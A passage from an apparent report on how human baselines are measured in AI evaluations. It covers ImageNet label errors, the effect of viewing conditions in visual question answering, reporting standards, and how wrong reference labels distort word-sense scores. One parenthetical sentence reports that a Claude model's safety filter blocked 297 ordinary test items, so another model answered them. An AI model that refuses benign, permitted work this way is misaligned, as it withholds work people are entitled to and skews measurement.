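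Half of the 2,000 photographs came from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a new collection that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The next table shows multi-label accuracy on both sets, with "Objects" referring to the 590 classes of inanimate things.

| | Original | ImageNetV2 | Objects, original | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
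|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50, an older model | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

On the original photographs, the best model beat two of the five people. E beat the model, and by McNemar's test a gap this large would have a 3.7% probability if E and the model were equally accurate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because E was the best of five people, which the team could only know after the test.

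Shankar and colleagues report that all five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the systems of early 2015. These people were better prepared than A1, who had 13 examples per class and no guide. But if "human-level" means what people can do after serious training, machines had not reached it in 2015, when He and colleagues said they had.

#### Dogs and everyday objects

People and models had trouble with different kinds of photographs, which the overall averages don't show. All five people mislabeled the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while all 72 models mislabeled the same 27, of which 19 showed objects. Leaving out the 118 dog breeds raises the people's accuracy on the original photographs by an average of 1.9 percentage points and the best model's by about half a point.

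The overall result therefore depends on how many of the test photographs show dogs. More than a tenth of the classes are dog breeds, which most people never need to distinguish and which are easy to learn from thousands of labelled examples. On a test with the same number of classes but only household objects, all five people would have scored higher than the best model.

#### Why people held steady

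Researchers had spent years choosing and adjusting their models using the original validation photographs. This can make a model fit the peculiarities of those photographs without making it better at recognising objects. Testing on new photographs can help reveal the problem, but accuracy may also drop because the new photographs are harder.

None of the five people's scores changed by more than a point between the two sets, so the new photographs were no harder for people. But every model lost between 5 and 8 points. On ImageNetV2, even labeller A, the least accurate of the five, beat the best model.

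The human scores don't show why the models dropped. The models may have been fitted too closely to the old photographs. Beyer and colleagues cite later work that attributes the drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected. Whatever the cause, the original set made the models of 2020 look too good compared with people, because a small change in the photographs was enough for them to fall behind.

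#### Labellers who were also authors

All five labellers co-wrote the study. Shankar and colleagues explain that they could hardly have persuaded anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images. But the five had an obvious interest in the result, and labellers A, B and C had already seen the test photographs and decided which labels were correct.

Remembering the photographs doesn't seem to have helped much. D and E, who had never seen them, averaged 96.5% on the original set, while A, B and C averaged 94.3%. An advantage from the guide is harder to rule out. Many classes have no clear boundary, and the people taking the test had set the boundaries in the guide themselves, while the models had to learn the boundaries from training labels that often followed other rules. This probably matters most for similar animals, where the people did worst anyway, and less for objects,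 where they had their largest lead over the models.

### Mistakes that were not mistakes

In 2020, Beyer and colleagues checked the whole validation set by a different method. For each doubtful photograph, five online raters judged which of up to eight candidate classes were present. The candidates came from the predictions of six models and the original label. The team then compared each model with the original labels on photographs where the two disagreed and the raters judged only one of them correct. The original labels were usually correct against early models, but the best models of 2020 were correct more often than the labels.

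In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues similarly found that people asked what was in a photograph were almost as likely to accept a model's answer as the ImageNet label.

Once a system agrees with careful raters more often than the reference labels do, those labels can no longer reliably show whether it is improving. Among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half, that gain was 0.51 points, so about half of their apparent progress was only in predicting the old labels.

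Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined the individual mistakes of a large network called ViT-3B. Even under the multi-label scoring of Shankar and colleagues, it had made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 photographs. A panel of five discussed the difficult ones, looked up class definitions and searched the web for similar pictures. The network had labelled one ordinary-looking yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found that taxis there looked exactly like this and accepted the answer.

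Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the network was right, the case was undecidable or the reference label was wrong. This raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. For a second model, Greedy Soups, the panel dismissed 92 of 198 new apparent mistakes. But the panel considered about 41% of ViT-3B's 378 real mistakes obvious to any person who knew the classes, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

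The panel's corrected labels also allowed a new comparison with labeller E on the 1,000 original photographs that E had labelled for Shankar and colleagues.

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Labeller E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Greedy Soups made 14 errors and E made 26. The paired test needs the number of errors they shared, which Vasudevan and colleagues don't report. If they shared none, *z* would be 12 / √40, or 1.9, just short of the usual threshold. If they shared two or more, it would be at least 2.0. Since A1 and GoogLeNet shared 30 errors, some overlap is very likely here too, so Greedy Soups' lead is probably real. ViT-3B's lead of four images and E's lead of about one image on objects are both too small to be meaningful.

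The review slightly favoured the models, because the panel re-examined all of their supposed mistakes but not E's. Still, the 2020 conclusion that the best trained person was slightly ahead on the original photographs no longer held by 2022, and the large human lead on objects had also disappeared.

### The labels in 2026

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong have grown as researchers have looked more carefully.

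| Who checked | How | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014 | Inspected the errors of A1 and GoogLeNet on 1,500 test images | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Online workers reviewed labels that an algorithm had flagged | 5.8% |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | Online raters judged several candidate classes at once | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | Trained annotators marked every noticeable object | about 12% |

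The figure for Northcutt and colleagues is the one Vasudevan and colleagues quote. The 15.7% comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which checked the original labels against those of Beyer and colleagues. The increase is partly because the first two methods could find errors only in photographs that had already been singled out.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough check. Seven people trained by the team drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first glance in each photograph. A third of the validation photographs show more than one of the 1,000 classes, well above the 18.2% that Shankar and colleagues found, and 3.8% show none. A second round of checking is still under way, though the team expects only minor changes.

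Guo finds that two careful checks, one by Beyer and colleagues and the other by Volkov and colleagues, agree on whether the original label is correct for only 86% of photographs. The 14% disagreement is many times larger than the gap between the best models and the best people, so the choice of labels could determine whether models or people score higher.

#### What the new labels do to model scores

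Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both the old and the new labels, leaving out the photographs that show none of the classes. The results for three of the models show the pattern.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, one object, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP2-g, trained on images with captions | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
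| GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 scores barely higher on the new labels, although they accept any noticeable object and so should raise nearly every model's score. Its training on ImageNet had already taught it to predict the original labels, including some of the wrong ones. GPT-5.4 gains five points, and in the last column, where the original label is wrong, the order of the three models reverses. So, as Beyer and colleagues found in 2020, a high score on the original labels still partly reflects how well a model has learned the quirks of those labels.

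The instructions given to a model also affect its score, much as the list and example photographs affected A1's. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o on 625 of the classes. It scored 70.9% on the original labels when it described each photograph freely and software matched the description to the nearest class. It scored 76.4% when it was given the full list of 1,000 names, with the same kind of matching for answers that weren't on the list. Qwen3-VL, an open model, scored higher with free description.

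GPT-4o was also useful as an annotator. Kisel and colleagues showed their annotators photographs on which it had disagreed with them, without revealing which answer was GPT-4o's. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues therefore let their annotators see suggestions from models, and they acknowledge that these may bias people towards certain labels. A comparison between people and models on such labels would have to allow for the models' influence on them.

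#### Photographs that every model gets wrong

Guo ran 66 publicly available classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, on the 50,000 photographs in the validation set. All 66 failed on 1,892 of them. According to the labels of Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these 1,892 photographs have a wrong label, and another 26% show several objects. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object, so people may not have an advantage on most of the photographs that every classifier failed on.

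In the same test on the new photographs of ImageNetV2, failures shared by all 66 classifiers made up 7.3% of the photographs, compared with 3.8% of the originals. A separate check by Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, found that 67% of the shared failures on ImageNetV2 had wrong labels. Without the wrong labels, the shares fall to about 2.4% for ImageNetV2 and 1.5% for the originals. Wrong labels therefore account for most of the difference, although the comparison is rough because the two checks followed different rules.

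This doesn't undo the result of Shankar and colleagues, who reviewed the labels of both sets before finding that models' accuracy dropped and people's didn't. But it makes a drop on ImageNetV2's original labels poor evidence that a newer model has the same weakness. Showing that would take a new test on reviewed labels.

The human scores also need updating. EVA-02's 91.4% on the new labels can't be compared directly with labeller E's 97.4%, because the two scores use different labels and different rules about which objects count. Volkov and colleagues' table includes no human scores. E's answers still exist, so a first step would be easy. Someone could score them against the new labels, as Vasudevan and colleagues did with theirs in 2022, and run the paired test against a current model on the same 1,000 photographs.

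## Answering questions about images: how testing conditions move the human score

The two ImageNet annotators had very different error rates, so the human score depends on who takes the test. The same group of people can also score very differently on the same questions, depending on how they take the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology measured this effect for visual question answering, in which a person or a system answers a question about an image, such as whether a cup is to the left or the right of a plate.

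The team drew 960 questions, 96 from each of ten existing tests, and reduced each question's options to the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. They recruited 100 people online and 20 in person, who answered 240 questions each. Another 33 people each answered 192 of the questions with more than two options to choose from. In total, the 153 participants gave 35,136 answers.

### Four ways of looking at a picture

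The image appeared for 80 milliseconds (about a twelfth of a second) or until the participant chose to move on. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. A patterned screen followed every image so that participants couldn't keep studying the afterimage.

Each participant answered questions under all four combinations, and each question appeared under all four for different participants, so differences between people or questions can't explain the results. The last column of the table shows how many of 20 vision-language models (which take both images and text) scored higher than people on the 960 questions.

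| Condition | Image | Question first appears | Human accuracy | Models ahead of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | no time limit | after the image | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | no time limit | before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

The models' answers are the same in every row. Seven models are therefore above or below human level depending only on how people took the test. (Two of the counts are close calls: one model leads by 0.2 points in the cued glimpse and another by 0.1 in free viewing.)

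The 14-point range in human accuracy also understates how much more people learned from a longer look, because a guess between two options is right half the time. If people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. By this estimate, they knew 34% of the answers after a glimpse and 62% in a guided search.

A glimpse of an image is long enough for people to get the gist of a scene, such as a kitchen or a busy street, but too short for them to move their eyes to a detail. Giving them time to look around raised accuracy by 8.8 points when the question came afterwards, though they still had to remember the image without knowing which part would matter. If they see the question first, they know which part matters and can look straight at it, given enough time. Seeing the question first added 5.2 points when people had time to search, but only 1.8 points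 when they had just a glimpse.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. People's accuracy was 24.4 points higher with a guided search than with a glimpse on RealWorldQA, a test built largely on photographs taken from vehicles. The difference was 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, where the task is to pick the caption that fits the picture.

### Restoring the answer options

Four of the ten tests originally offered more than two options for most questions. The 33 extra participants answered 192 questions from these tests with all the original options, which averaged about four per question. The models answered the questions both with two options and with all the original ones. Fourteen models process the image and the question together, while the other six encode the image separately and choose the option that best matches it.

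With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. If people know the same share of answers as before, an accuracy of *a* with two options should become 1.5*a* − 0.5 with four. The last column gives this prediction.

| | Two options | Original options | Predicted from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, glimpse | 59.2% | 41.1% | 38.8% |
| People, cued glimpse | 62.3% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| People, free viewing | 67.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
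| People, guided search | 73.6% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| 14 models that read image and question together | 74.9% | 56.5% | 62.4% |
| 6 models that encode the image separately | 50.6% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

People scored 16 to 21 points lower with the original answer options than with only two, almost entirely because they made fewer lucky guesses. The 14 stronger models lost about six points more than guessing predicts, perhaps because the extra options included wrong answers that they were prone to choose. The other six models were guessing in both versions. The advantage of a guided search over a glimpse was similar in both, at 14.4 points with two options and 16.7 with the original ones.

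The comparison with people changed for some models. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was 8 points ahead of people in a guided search with two options but 6.5 points behind with the original options. The number of models ahead of people fell from eight to six.

A human score from one format can't serve as the baseline for a model tested in another. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for solutions to laboratory problems. When OpenAI tested its o3 model with one correct option per question, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When the makers of the test later asked both models to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

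Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores for its chemistry and biology tests, so Reed and colleagues added them to Google's chart. For the virology test, they had to compare experts who took the harder version with a model that took the easier one, and they say so in a note. Without the note, a reader would assume the model had outscored experts on the same version.

### Published scores and measured ones

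Three of the ten tests came with a published human score. The next table compares these with the results of *HumanVQA*.

| Test | Published human score | Lowest of the four conditions | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 47.8% | 60.6% |

The published score for Winoground is close to the guided-search result, but the published score for V* is 38 points higher than the guided-search result. The V* questions are about small details in large, high-resolution images. According to the guessing formula, people in a guided search knew the answer to only about one in five of these questions.

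The comparison is rough because the published scores cover each full test in its original format, while the new ones cover 96 two-option questions. But these differences don't explain the gap. A sample of 96 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the original V* offers up to four options, which should have lowered the published score. The published MMVP score also follows a stricter rule, counting a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right.

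The team mainly suspects that the display lowered people's scores. Participants saw each image at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and couldn't zoom in. On one V* question, 13 of the 14 stronger models answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did in any condition. Widening the images from 2.5 to 6.7 inches raised accuracy across all questions by only 2.7 points. The team suggests that the smallest details were unreadable at every size used. A version with zoom could test this. Haste may also have contributed, since people's median viewing time was only about two seconds in the two conditions with no time limit.

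The published scores aren't wrong. The team points out that the earlier researchers only wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, and a score of 98.95% shows that. It becomes misleading when someone uses it as the level a model has to beat. A model that scored 85% on V* would be 14 points below the published human score but 24 points above the measured one.

### A reference instead of a ceiling

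For comparisons with models, the team recommends the guided search. Of the four conditions, it is the closest to how models take these tests, since models usually receive the question along with the image. It also gave the most consistent results. The people who saw a question all agreed on the answer 45% of the time, compared with 22% after a glimpse. If every laboratory used this procedure, their human scores would be comparable.

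The 81.0% is an average over individuals using a fixed display. The team calls it a standard reference and warns against treating it as a human ceiling, the best that people can do. Each of the 20 models, even the weakest, correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people in the guided search got wrong. For the 11 strongest models, 76% of these questions came from V*, RealWorldQA and MME-RealWorld, which supplied only 30% of all questions. People did worst on these three tests because they use high-resolution images, which the display limited most.

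The published scores give a rough idea of how much a better display might matter. V* makes up a tenth of the questions. If people had scored the published 98.95% on it instead of 60.6%, their overall accuracy in the guided search would have been 84.8%. That would have put them ahead of two of the six models that beat them, GPT-4.1-mini (83.5%) and Qwen2.5-3B (83.4%). Using the published MMVP score as well would raise their accuracy to about 86%, still below the other four models. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best of the 20, scored 93.5%, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on the small screen.

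For tests that depend on fine detail, the team advises either letting people zoom in or labelling their score as limited by the display. The team also asks researchers to report the viewing time, the order of image and question, the size and resolution of the image, the viewing distance, the answer format, the number of people who answered each question and how much they agreed.

### What reports leave out

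The team audited 101 reports and found little of this information. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only the report on V* stated the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, but a reader can't tell which of the four conditions their tests resembled.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines for large general-purpose models. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. They drew on research on measurement and AI testing to develop a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines.

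*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes several of their recommendations in its reporting standard. Testers should choose the number of people with a power analysis, which calculates in advance how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. They should disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group. They should report the same statistics for human scores as for model scores, including a margin of error. The report should also state how much time people had and used, which tools they could use, what motivated them to do well and whether any seemed not to try.

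Power analysis is rare even where researchers depend entirely on human judgment. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined language-technology papers in which people rate text written by models. Of these papers, 77% reported the number of raters and 29% reported their pay, but none used a power analysis to set the sample size.

### Pay, preparation and tools

Pay has a smaller measured effect than viewing time or answer format. *ChatBench* (2025) ran two pilot studies, the second with a small reward for correct answers, and compared their results on mathematics questions. Average accuracy was higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons, some of which involved people working with an AI model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy didn't make raters more accurate overall. But on cases an AI model had got wrong, raters working without AI help scored 67.1% with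 the bonus and 61.4% without it. The statistical evidence for that difference is borderline. If the difference is real, poor pay lowers people's accuracy most on hard cases, where they might otherwise outperform the system.

Money makes no such difference to the system. *Artificial Effort* (2026) offered 23 language models payment in the task text, and their average accuracy was 68.6% with the offer and 68.1% without it. Leaving out incentives therefore risks lowering only the human score.

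Preparation can also determine which people the human baseline represents. Tedeschi and colleagues report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that, for six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, online workers first practised on 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median could take the test. The "human" score therefore represents the better-performing half of the workers. Feedback during practice may also matter, as discussed later for lay people who predicted reoffending.

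Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the system. This is a sensible default, but identical conditions aren't always fair. People may need a readable survey page even when plain text is enough for the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows such differences if the report discloses them.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, shows how much work a strong expert baseline takes. Its baseline came from 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields, who each spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the topic before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task with equal time and computing power. An AI model wrote the code for them, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

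The human score on each task is the best of these attempts, so it tends to be higher than a typical expert's score. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. A system that falls just short of this baseline may still outperform the average expert.

### What a cheap baseline can support

The practical objection to all this is that it takes money and time. Preparation for *TasteVal* alone took between 96 and 384 paid hours. In a hypothetical example from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which comes to as much as $24,000 before bonuses. Recruiting people also takes time, and a developer may have a new version of the system before the experts have finished.

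Cost is a weaker objection to careful human testing when the task needs no expertise. The 100 online participants in *HumanVQA* earned $14 an hour and had at most 140 minutes each, so their pay totaled at most about $3,300. Carefully controlling the viewing conditions added little to that cost, and other researchers can reuse the answers.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which is about testing people and AI as a team, accepts that involving people could slow development. It proposes shared testing platforms and a tiered approach, with small, simple tests first and larger ones only for systems that show promise. The tiered approach would also suit human baselines, since a system that scores far below a few students doesn't need to be compared with specialists.

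It also proposes replacing some of the people with AI models trained to imitate them, though it warns that current ones probably miss the effects of fatigue and the variety of real users. *HumanVQA* tried a simpler version of this idea by telling 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each of the four viewing conditions. The results were discouraging, because the accuracy of the predictions varied by at most 3 points between conditions, while people's accuracy varied by 14.

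Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers who can't feasibly obtain a human baseline should explain why, preferably with an estimate of the cost, and offer another point of comparison, such as scores that a panel of experts agreed in advance would be a cause for concern. Such scores can inform a decision about a system's risks, but they don't measure human accuracy, so they can't support a claim that the system has matched it.

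A baseline from a handful of people can also show that a task is solvable and that its instructions make sense. Testers can give people a random sample of the questions and compare their answers with the system's on that sample alone, which allows the same paired test as for A1 and GoogLeNet. The result then applies to the people who took part, under the conditions they worked in, and the claim should describe both.

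Such a baseline can detect smaller gaps when more people take part. With 100 participants, the 95% interval for the guided search extends about 1.6 points to either side of 81.0%. With five participants answering as many questions each, it would be at least √20 (about 4.5) times as wide, or at least 7 points to either side. Five people would probably be enough to show that Gemini-3.8-Flash, at 93.5%, is more accurate than people under these conditions, but far too few to show the same for Qwen2.5-3B, at 83.4%.

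## Choosing the sense of a word: when the reference answers are wrong

Wrong reference labels lower the score of a careful person and raise the score of a system that has learned to make the same mistakes. This can change a ranking, as it did in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. In one test sentence, American companies won "stakes in just two of the 10 auctioned fields". WordNet, the electronic dictionary that supplies the possible answers, has 17 senses of the noun "field", including enclosed farmland, a battlefield and land with something valuable underneath. The companies were bidding for oil fields, but the reference label was farmland, so a system that chose the right sense lost the point.

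People had written these labels, and two annotators working independently typically chose the same sense for roughly 80% of words. Researchers came to treat this figure as a ceiling, reasoning that no system can be right more often than people agree on what is right. In 2020, Bevilacqua and Navigli's EWISER became the first system to score above 80%, according to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Maru and colleagues published a new version of the test, correcting the labels that a linguist had found inaccurate. They also left out one of the five older test sets that made up the original and all words with only one possible sense, which reduced the test from 7,253 items to 4,917.

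### The second correction

In September 2026, Philippov and colleagues published another round of corrections. Most of them work for Glite, a company building a dictionary for language learners. They ran eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the test and flagged the 363 items on which at least six variants rejected the 2022 label. Three professional lexicographers then each chose a sense for every flagged item, without seeing the old label, the models' choices or one another's answers.

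A sense became the new label if at least two of the three lexicographers chose it. This changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The team removed the other 56 items, 27 because at least two lexicographers could not answer and 29 because all three chose different senses. In one removed item, a writer wishes that politicians were "mute", but WordNet defines the adjective only as unable to speak because of deafness.

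The next table shows how six systems score on the remaining 4,861 items under each set of labels. The systems' answers are the same in every column.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
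| ConSeC, a specialised system | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

On the original labels, SANDWiCH is ahead of all three general-purpose language models. On the 2026 labels, it is about ten points behind them. The order of the three language models also changes, and a different one leads them in each column. Those gaps are too small to mean much. GPT-5.5's final lead over Claude Fable 5 is 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.1 points in Claude's favour to about 1 point in GPT-5.5's. (Claude's safety filter blocked 297 of the items, so the team had another Claude model answer them.)

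The only human score on this test that Philippov and colleagues cite comes from Meconi and colleagues, who in 2025 had one expert answer 400 randomly chosen items. The expert scored 91.25% on the 2022 labels, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 82.5%. The three language models in the table score about 92% on the same labels, level with the expert. We can't tell whether they are still level on the corrected 2026 labels without rescoring the expert's answers.

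### How wrong labels change a score

Take a yes-or-no task on which a person or system has a true accuracy of *a*, and suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong. An answer earns a point if it and the label are both right. It also earns a point if both are wrong, because on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are the same answer. If the mistakes in the answers are independent of the mistakes in the labels, then

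measured score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*.

With 5% of the labels wrong, a person with a true accuracy of 99% scores 94.1%, and a system with a true accuracy of 96% scores 91.4%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7 because wrong labels multiply every gap by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 23% more items. But the person still scores higher than the system as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

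The order can change if the system shares some of the labels' errors. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 items have wrong labels. The person's mistakes are still independent of the labels, but the system gives the same wrong answer as the label on 30 of the 50.

| | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 990 | 960 |
| Points gained by matching a wrong label | 0.5 | 30 |
| Points lost for a right answer | 49.5 | 20 |
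| Points lost for a wrong answer | 9.5 | 10 |
| Measured score | 94.1% | 97.0% |

(The half-items are averages.) The system makes four times as many mistakes as the person but scores almost three points higher.

If *s* is the share of all items on which a system repeats a wrong label, the measured score is

*a* − *e* + 2*s*.

Each repeated error counts twice, because the system loses no point for its own mistake and none for the wrong label. In the example, the system scores higher than the person once it repeats 16 of the 50 wrong labels.

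### Where shared errors come from

Annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern. Someone working quickly through a list of 17 senses may pick a common one near the top, or two annotators may read an ambiguous instruction the same way. If people with the same habits label both the training data and the test, a system can learn those habits and score higher by repeating them, as happened on ImageNet. A person who has never seen the training labels doesn't have this advantage.

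Most specialised systems for this task are trained on SemCor, a collection of 226,036 words that people labelled by sense. Philippov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to relabel all of it, and the new label differed from the existing one for 21% of the words. Some of those differences are surely the model's mistakes. To find out whether the new labels were better overall, the team retrained three older systems on them and changed nothing else.

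All three systems improved, by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the test's original labels and by 5.3 to 6.2 points on the 2022 labels. People had written both sets of labels before GPT-5.5 existed, so the systems can't have gained merely by learning to agree with GPT-5.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from words used in a less common sense. Accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on those words and fell slightly on words used in their most common sense. SemCor's annotators had apparently chosen the most common sense too often, and the systems had learned to do the same.

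The 211 changed labels give a rough measure of how often systems repeat errors in the test itself. ConSeC gave the old, wrong answer on 79 of them (37%) and Claude Fable 5 on 17 (8%). GPT-5.5 did so on only 5, but that figure means little because an item could be flagged only if most variants of GPT-5.5 rejected its label. Some of ConSeC's 79 matches may not come from its training, since some senses are easy for anyone to confuse. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the matches, because the flagged items averaged 7.7 possible answers.

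### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Inter-annotator agreement is how often two people give the same item the same label when they work independently. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task and their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect system agrees with each annotator 90% of the time, because it matches all of that annotator's right answers.

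More generally, a system with accuracy *x* agrees with one of these annotators on a fraction 0.1 + 0.8*x* of the items, which exceeds 82% only when *x* exceeds 90%. So if mistakes are independent, a system that passes the supposed ceiling is more accurate than the annotators.

The same reasoning applies to the 80% agreement between annotators in word sense disambiguation. If two annotators are equally accurate and rarely make the same mistake, each is right about 89% of the time (√0.80). A perfect system would then score about 89% against either annotator's labels, and more against labels that combine several people's answers.

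The belief that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on system performance has persisted. Boguslav and Cohen looked for evidence of such a ceiling in 2017 and found none, but they found 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored above it. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists many later works that repeat the claim, including a 2021 paper by Bevilacqua and others, published after EWISER had passed 80%. The belief can also waste money. In 2015, Hill and colleagues collected a new set of human judgments of word similarity, partly because systems had already reached the "ceiling" on the older sets.

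Richie and colleagues tested the claim with simulated annotators. Each item is a number *x*, and an annotator answers "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). When *x* is 1, for example, an annotator says "yes" 73% of the time, so two annotators agree on that item about 61% of the time. A model that always gives the more likely answer agrees with each annotator 73% of the time there.

In each of 100 runs, two annotators labelled the same 100 test items and split 1,000 training items evenly between them. A simple model then learned from their training labels. Agreement was measured with F1, which combines the share of positives found with the share of "yes" answers that are correct. The annotators' average F1 was 0.58 against each other, while the model's was 0.67 against them. The training labels were imperfect, but their random errors largely cancelled out over 1,000 items.

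The team then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different standards for a "yes", making their answers more consistent, or hiding from the model some of the information they used. The model stayed ahead in a wide range of settings but fell behind when the hidden information mattered enough.

In these simulations, the annotators' errors are mostly random. A system that has learned their systematic mistakes can also agree with them more often than they agree with one another, without being more accurate. Exceeding the annotators' agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that a system is better than people.

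### A proof that a system is superhuman

With two further assumptions, agreement can show that a system is more accurate than people, even if nobody knows the right answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves an upper limit for the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit for the system's. If the system's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

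The limit for annotators assumes that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible, because easy items are easy for everyone. For any two annotators,

share of items they agree on ≥ share both get right ≥ (accuracy of one) × (accuracy of the other).

If we average over all pairs of annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves, we find that their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement. For a large group that agrees 82% of the time, the limit is 90.6%, close to the 90% in the earlier example.

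The system's agreement with a reference, usually the annotators' majority vote, is a lower limit on its true accuracy if, wherever the vote is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. Under that assumption, the system gains no more points by matching wrong votes than it loses by being right when the vote is wrong.

Xu and colleagues applied the two limits to published results on three language tests. In SST-2, a system labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. SST-5 is the same task with a five-point scale. In SNLI, the system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

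| Test | Upper limit, average annotator | Approximate limit | Best system's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| SST-2 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| SST-5 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |

The approximate limit leaves out the pairing of annotators with themselves, which inflates the strict limit when there are only three or five annotators. Using the approximate limit and allowing for sample size, the team has more than 99.9% confidence that the best SNLI system beats the average annotator, but only 62% confidence for the best SST-2 system, because that test is much smaller. On SST-5, the method can't show that any of the listed systems is better than people.

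These results depend on the assumption about items where the vote is wrong, and those are the items where shared errors occur. In the example with 1,000 items, the system gives the right answer on only 20 of the 50 wrongly labelled items and repeats the wrong label on the other 30. The assumption fails, and the supposed lower limit of 97.0% is above the system's true accuracy of 96.0%.

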